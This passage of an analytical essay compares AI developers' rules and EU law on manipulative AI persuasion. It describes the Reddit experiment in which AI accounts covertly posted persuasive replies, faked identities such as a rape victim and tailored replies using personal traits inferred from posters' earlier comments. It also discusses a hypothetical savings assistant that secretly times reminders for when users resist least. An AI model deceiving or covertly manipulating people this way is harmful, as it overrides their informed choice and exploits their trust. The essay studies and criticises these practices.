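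Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, report that language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, another model compared them, and the system posted the winner after a random delay. Some replies also drew on the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had inferred from their earlier posts. The forum's moderators say in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

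The researchers argued that people on the forum had asked for opposing views, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that the study was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on AI comments. They had also checked each comment for harm before posting it. The university's ethics commission called the risks minimal but gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

The moderators rejected this defence. They complained to the university, asked for an apology and said the results should not be published. Reddit's top lawyer called the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment" and said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university then told 404 Media that the results would not be published. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators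 rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst said that people who take part in a study are providing a service and must know about the risks, even if they are low.

Before anyone knew about the experiment, users had given the AI accounts "deltas", which the forum uses to mark comments that changed someone's mind. That approval did not predict the anger that followed once people found out. A bank that defends secret timing by citing its customers' current satisfaction could face similar anger if they learned of it.

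The Reddit study is only partly comparable to the bank's case. People may have been angrier about the invented rape victim than about the secrecy, and the forum had banned AI comments. Bank customers who received true but carefully timed reminders would probably be less upset. But the people on Reddit had at least asked for someone to change their minds, whereas the savings app's user had asked only for general help with money. The best-documented reactions also come from the moderators and Reddit, who may not speak for most users. Finally, the researchers defended the study mainly by its value to society, so the paternalistic exception hardly covers it.

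The case is also a problem for the publicity principle. The researchers defended their methods after the study, but they asked the moderators not to reveal their names. A rule that requires only that people be willing to defend a method in public might have allowed the experiment.

Jaidka and Ahmed audited 1,532 of the AI comments in the Reddit case. They found that 43% claimed an identity, such as a profession or a traumatic past, and that 65% appealed to first-hand experience, which a language model doesn't have. They couldn't tell which model had written which comment, or which comments had used the posters' personal details, because the public data didn't include that information. They could study the comments only because the researchers had told the moderators about the accounts. An auditor of the savings assistant would likewise depend on the bank choosing to share its records, unless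 the law required it to.

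## What do AI developers' rules and European law say about beneficial influence?

Anthropic tells its Claude models not to exploit people's biases, and makes no exception for cases where this would benefit them. The European Union's AI Act is more permissive. It prohibits manipulative AI only when it causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, so a system that tricks its users into saving more would usually fall outside the ban. The system could still break European consumer or data protection law.

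### Anthropic's rules for Claude

Anthropic uses a long public document, *Claude's Constitution*, to train Claude and to explain how it wants Claude to behave. In it, Askell and Carlsmith list the ways Claude may try to change someone's mind. It can share evidence, give demonstrations, make well-reasoned arguments, and appeal to emotions or self-interest "in ways that are accurate and relevant". Claude may therefore remind a parent who smokes that smoking could kill them before their young children grow up, but it may not exaggerate the risk to frighten the parent.

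Askell and Carlsmith describe manipulation as trying to influence someone's beliefs or actions through illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency". Like most philosophers' definitions, theirs doesn't mention harm, so Claude would break the rule by manipulating the smoker even if the smoker quit and was grateful. They also rule out white lies, such as pretending to love a gift, although people usually tell them out of kindness. They want honesty to work almost like one of Claude's absolute limits, which include never helping to build biological weapons, though it isn't one.

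Claude is still supposed to care how its users' lives go in the long run, "without being paternalistic or dishonest". If a user wants to do something Claude thinks unwise, Claude can say so and then help anyway. Askell and Carlsmith accept people relying on Claude as long as they would endorse that reliance on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. This standard resembles Thaler and Sunstein's aim of making people better off as judged by themselves, but it doesn't permit Claude to pursue that aim covertly.

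According to the document, Claude should also suspect that it is manipulating someone if it wouldn't be comfortable revealing how it is influencing them, or if it expects them to be upset when they find out. The second condition is stricter than the publicity principle, because a method that somebody is willing to defend in public may still upset people, as the Reddit experiment did.

These rules leave two gaps for a system like the savings assistant, the first of which concerns defaults. The sentence about biases covers techniques for convincing people "that things are true", and a preset transfer doesn't convince anyone. The broader definition of manipulation does cover actions, but it leaves open whether relying on inertia bypasses someone's rational agency. Neil Levy, who thinks a default is a kind of advice, would probably say it doesn't.

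The other gap is that the honesty rules apply only to what Claude itself tells people. Suppose a bank asks Claude to write software that finds the hour at which each customer is least likely to object. Claude would follow its rules on avoiding harm, which require it to weigh harms against benefits and consider whether the people affected consented. The bank's argument that its customers will save more would count in its favor, but it would not excuse Claude manipulating the customers itself. Businesses that build products on Claude also may not tell it to use "genuinely deceptive tactics that could harm users", a rule that does include a harm condition.

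### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) promised not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. The promise applies even when no one is harmed. But it appears under a principle about humanity staying in control of AI, alongside a reference to civic life, so OpenAI may have been thinking more of propaganda campaigns than of savings apps.

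OpenAI also wanted to avoid being paternalistic, so it let users override as many of its instructions as possible. It gave wide latitude to businesses that build on its models, trusting that any that restricted their users too much would lose out to competitors. Competition gives less protection against covert influence, because customers won't leave an app over something they haven't noticed. OpenAI promised to be open about the important rules behind its models' behaviour in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It encouraged other businesses to do the same but didn't require them to.

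OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a new version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is close to the idea of a boost. Contacting users when their resistance is low weakens that ability, even if they end up with more money. A preset transfer is harder to judge, because it helps someone act on a goal they already have but also makes part of the decision for them.

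The update also explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. This understanding could make the model's advice much better, as Sunstein hopes for choice engines, but the same memories could reveal when a user is tired.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found the two versions "philosophically and practically similar". Its main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Manipulation that helps the user is a difficult case because honesty and human agency count against it, while care for the user may seem to count in its favour.

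### What the AI Act prohibits

The AI Act's ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), has applied since February 2025. A company that breaks the ban can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission understands the ban. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

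The ban applies to companies that supply an AI system and to those that use one, but only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques materially distort someone's behaviour, or are meant to.
3. They do this by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that the person decides something they otherwise wouldn't have.
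4. The result is significant harm to that person or to others, or such harm is reasonably likely.

Suppose a bank offers the savings assistant to customers in the EU. The assistant's choice of hour probably meets the condition about techniques. The Commission says manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or "situational factors" that make people easier to influence, and being tired late at night seems to be such a factor.

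The bank couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody had meant to manipulate anyone. The Commission points out that a system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learn them because they earn better ratings from people, as the model that Williams and colleagues tested did. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation, provided the company has taken suitable precautions against significant harm.

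It is less clear whether the assistant distorts behaviour substantially, as the Commission says it must. The Commission also says that an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. The assistant's users don't know how it might affect theirs.

Authorities normally ask how an average member of the affected group would react, a test borrowed from consumer law. The test works badly for personalised messages. In the earlier example, 3% of users cancelled after a morning reminder and 2% after a late one, so the timing changed the decisions of about ten users in every 1,000. The average user would have kept the transfer either way. The Commission allows authorities to consider particular individuals when manipulation is highly personalised, which might let them take those ten users into account.

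The harm condition is the hardest to meet. Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and the Commission considers how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Take a user who moves €100 into savings at the start of each month, earning 5% a year, instead of paying off a card that charges 20%. Over a year, with simple interest, this costs them

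€100 × 15% × (12 + 11 + … + 1)/12 = €97.50

If 10,000 users did the same, they would lose almost €1 million in total. The Commission considers the number of people affected relevant, but says the effect on individuals must be significant in every case, so these small losses might not be enough.

For someone who can barely pay the rent, €97.50 could be a serious loss. A separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), protects people whose age, disability or social or economic position makes them easier to exploit, which may include people with too much debt. This ban can apply even if the system doesn't impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision, but only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

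### Consent, medical treatment and quitting smoking

The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which the Act doesn't prohibit. Persuasion is open about what the AI system is trying to do and gives people accurate information to help them decide. Manipulation is mostly covert and often exploits cognitive biases. The Commission says it often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense, but doesn't include this in its test for manipulation.

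One of the Commission's examples of manipulation closely resembles the savings assistant. In the example, a system secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. The bank's assistant also watches for a moment of low resistance. The main difference is that the shoppers lose money, while the assistant's user may gain.

Consent can make an otherwise suspect technique lawful. The Commission imagines an AI system that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a foreign language faster. It doesn't regard this as manipulation if the system discloses what it does and users freely agree to it. Users can't notice each hidden stimulus, but they know the stimuli are there and what they are for, much like the patient who lets her physiotherapist choose whatever wording will keep her exercising.

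Recital 29, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's rules, says the bans also shouldn't affect medical treatment that follows the law and medical standards, if the patient or a legal representative explicitly consents. The Commission gives the example of subliminal techniques for treating a mental illness or helping with physical rehabilitation.

The Commission also gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards healthier lives and help them quit bad habits such as smoking. It places the chatbot outside the ban because significant harm is unlikely. The Commission says that quitting may be unpleasant for a while, but that this is "outweighed by the long-term benefits for users' health". The example doesn't mention consent. The Commission adds only that the chatbot makes no hidden attempts to influence decisions "beyond promoting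 healthy habits".

This is very close to the paternalistic exception, since the method is subliminal and its good results keep it outside the ban. But the Commission is deciding only whether the ban applies, not whether the chatbot is ethical. A smoker who knows the risks and wants to keep smoking could reasonably resent the chatbot. The Commission also places fake phishing emails outside the ban when an employer uses AI to trick staff into clicking on them by exploiting their biases without their knowledge, if the purpose is to teach them about security and no significant harm results.

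Good intentions don't protect a company if harm is likely. In another of the Commission's examples, a company designs a chatbot to help people stay healthy, but the chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise too hard, without rest or water. The ban applies if the company could reasonably have expected some of them to follow this advice and suffer something like a heart attack, and hadn't taken steps to prevent it.

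### Three ways to encourage saving

The differences between the rules are easiest to see in three versions of the savings app, each of which would move €50 a month into a user's savings.

- **Disclosed preset.** The bank sets up the transfer and tells the user why, admits that many people leave such settings alone, and explains how to cancel.
- **Truthful loss-framed reminder.** At noon, every user gets the message "If you cancel now, you'll have €600 less in savings a year from today."
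- **Covert assistant.** The system sends the same message at whatever hour each user is least likely to object, and doesn't tell them.

The table shows how the general rules would probably apply.

| Version | Anthropic's rules | OpenAI's values | AI Act ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed preset | Probably allowed, because the bank hides nothing | Fits if the user wants to save | Doesn't apply |
| Truthful reminder | Allowed if it leaves no false impression | Honest, but supports agency better if it gives both sides | Doesn't apply |
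| Covert assistant | Forbidden, even if the user gains | Conflicts with transparency and human agency | Probably doesn't apply unless significant harm is likely |

The reminder is true but incomplete, since a user who cancels will also have €600 more to spend. Askell and Carlsmith forbid Claude to create false impressions through "selective emphasis" or "deceptive framing", but they don't expect it to give every fact equal weight. If someone asks whether they could have saved a pet that died of a preventable illness, Claude can point out that hindsight makes things clearer than they were at the time. Most bank customers know that money they don't save is still theirs, so the reminder is unlikely to mislead them. The bank could remove any doubt by adding "You would have that money to spend instead."

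The rules differ sharply only on the covert assistant. Anthropic's rules forbid it from choosing the hour as it does, because of how that method works. Under the AI Act, an authority that had proved the method manipulative would still have to show that significant harm was likely.

### Other European laws

A practice that the AI Act doesn't ban may still break other laws. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, part of the EU's consumer law, prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that could lead consumers to make commercial decisions they wouldn't otherwise make. The Commission notes that consumer law doesn't require significant harm. An authority doesn't have to prove that a practice changed anyone's behaviour, only that it was likely to affect an average consumer's decision.

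The savings assistant's late reminders could fall under this law, although the bank would argue that they don't affect the average consumer. The Court of Justice made that argument a little harder in 2024, when it held that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's ability to decide. In an earlier case, it had also found that accurate information can be misleading if a company presents it in a way that distorts the decision, so showing that a loss-framed message is true wouldn't be a complete defence.

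Data protection law applies to how the bank finds the right hour. Companies have to process personal data lawfully, fairly and openly, and collect no more than they need. A bank that stored months of customers' reactions to work out when they were weakest would struggle to show that this was fair, particularly if it had told them only that it used their data to "improve the service". Consent must be free and informed where the law requires it.

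The Digital Services Act prohibits dark patterns without requiring significant harm, but it covers online platforms, and a bank's own app probably isn't one.

All these laws are hard to enforce against influence that nobody notices. Anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a national authority, but the savings assistant's users have no reason to suspect that anyone chose the timing of their reminders. Authorities can also investigate without a complaint, though they would need some reason to look at that bank.

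### Should the law require harm?

The best argument for requiring harm is that manipulation is hard to define and the penalties are very large. Philosophers still disagree about whether a default gives people a reason or bypasses their reasoning, and it would be unfair for a €35 million fine to depend on the answer. The Commission favours a narrow reading of the bans, partly because breaking them brings the highest fines. Requiring harm also keeps the bans from covering systems that help people, such as the phishing exercise, and leaves lesser cases to consumer law.

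But the condition doesn't fit the Commission's stated purpose for the ban, which is to protect people's dignity and autonomy and to stop AI systems from reducing them to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". A bank can use its customers as tools while making them richer. Waldron makes much the same complaint about nudging, that giving people what they want isn't the same as respecting how they choose it.

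Harm can also be hard to prove, as the difficulty of measuring nudges' benefits suggests. To show that the assistant left a user worse off, an authority would have to work out from records that the bank holds what the user would have done without it. The Commission acknowledges that psychological harm can build up slowly and is hard to measure. A company that never checks whether its users are better off may therefore be harder to prosecute than one that does, although the Commission also considers what harm the company could have foreseen.

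Carroll and colleagues raise the possibility of treating the loss of autonomy as a harm in itself, which would be one way to close the gap. But the ban already requires the system to impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. If that impairment also counted as significant harm, the harm condition would add almost nothing, and the smoking chatbot might become illegal.

The case for a harm condition is weaker when a developer writes rules for its own models. If Anthropic draws the line too strictly, Claude will sometimes send a less persuasive message than it could have, but nobody gets fined, and Anthropic can revise the rule. But Anthropic could relax the rule just as easily. Askell and Carlsmith expect the document to change in important ways and admit that Claude doesn't always behave as it describes.
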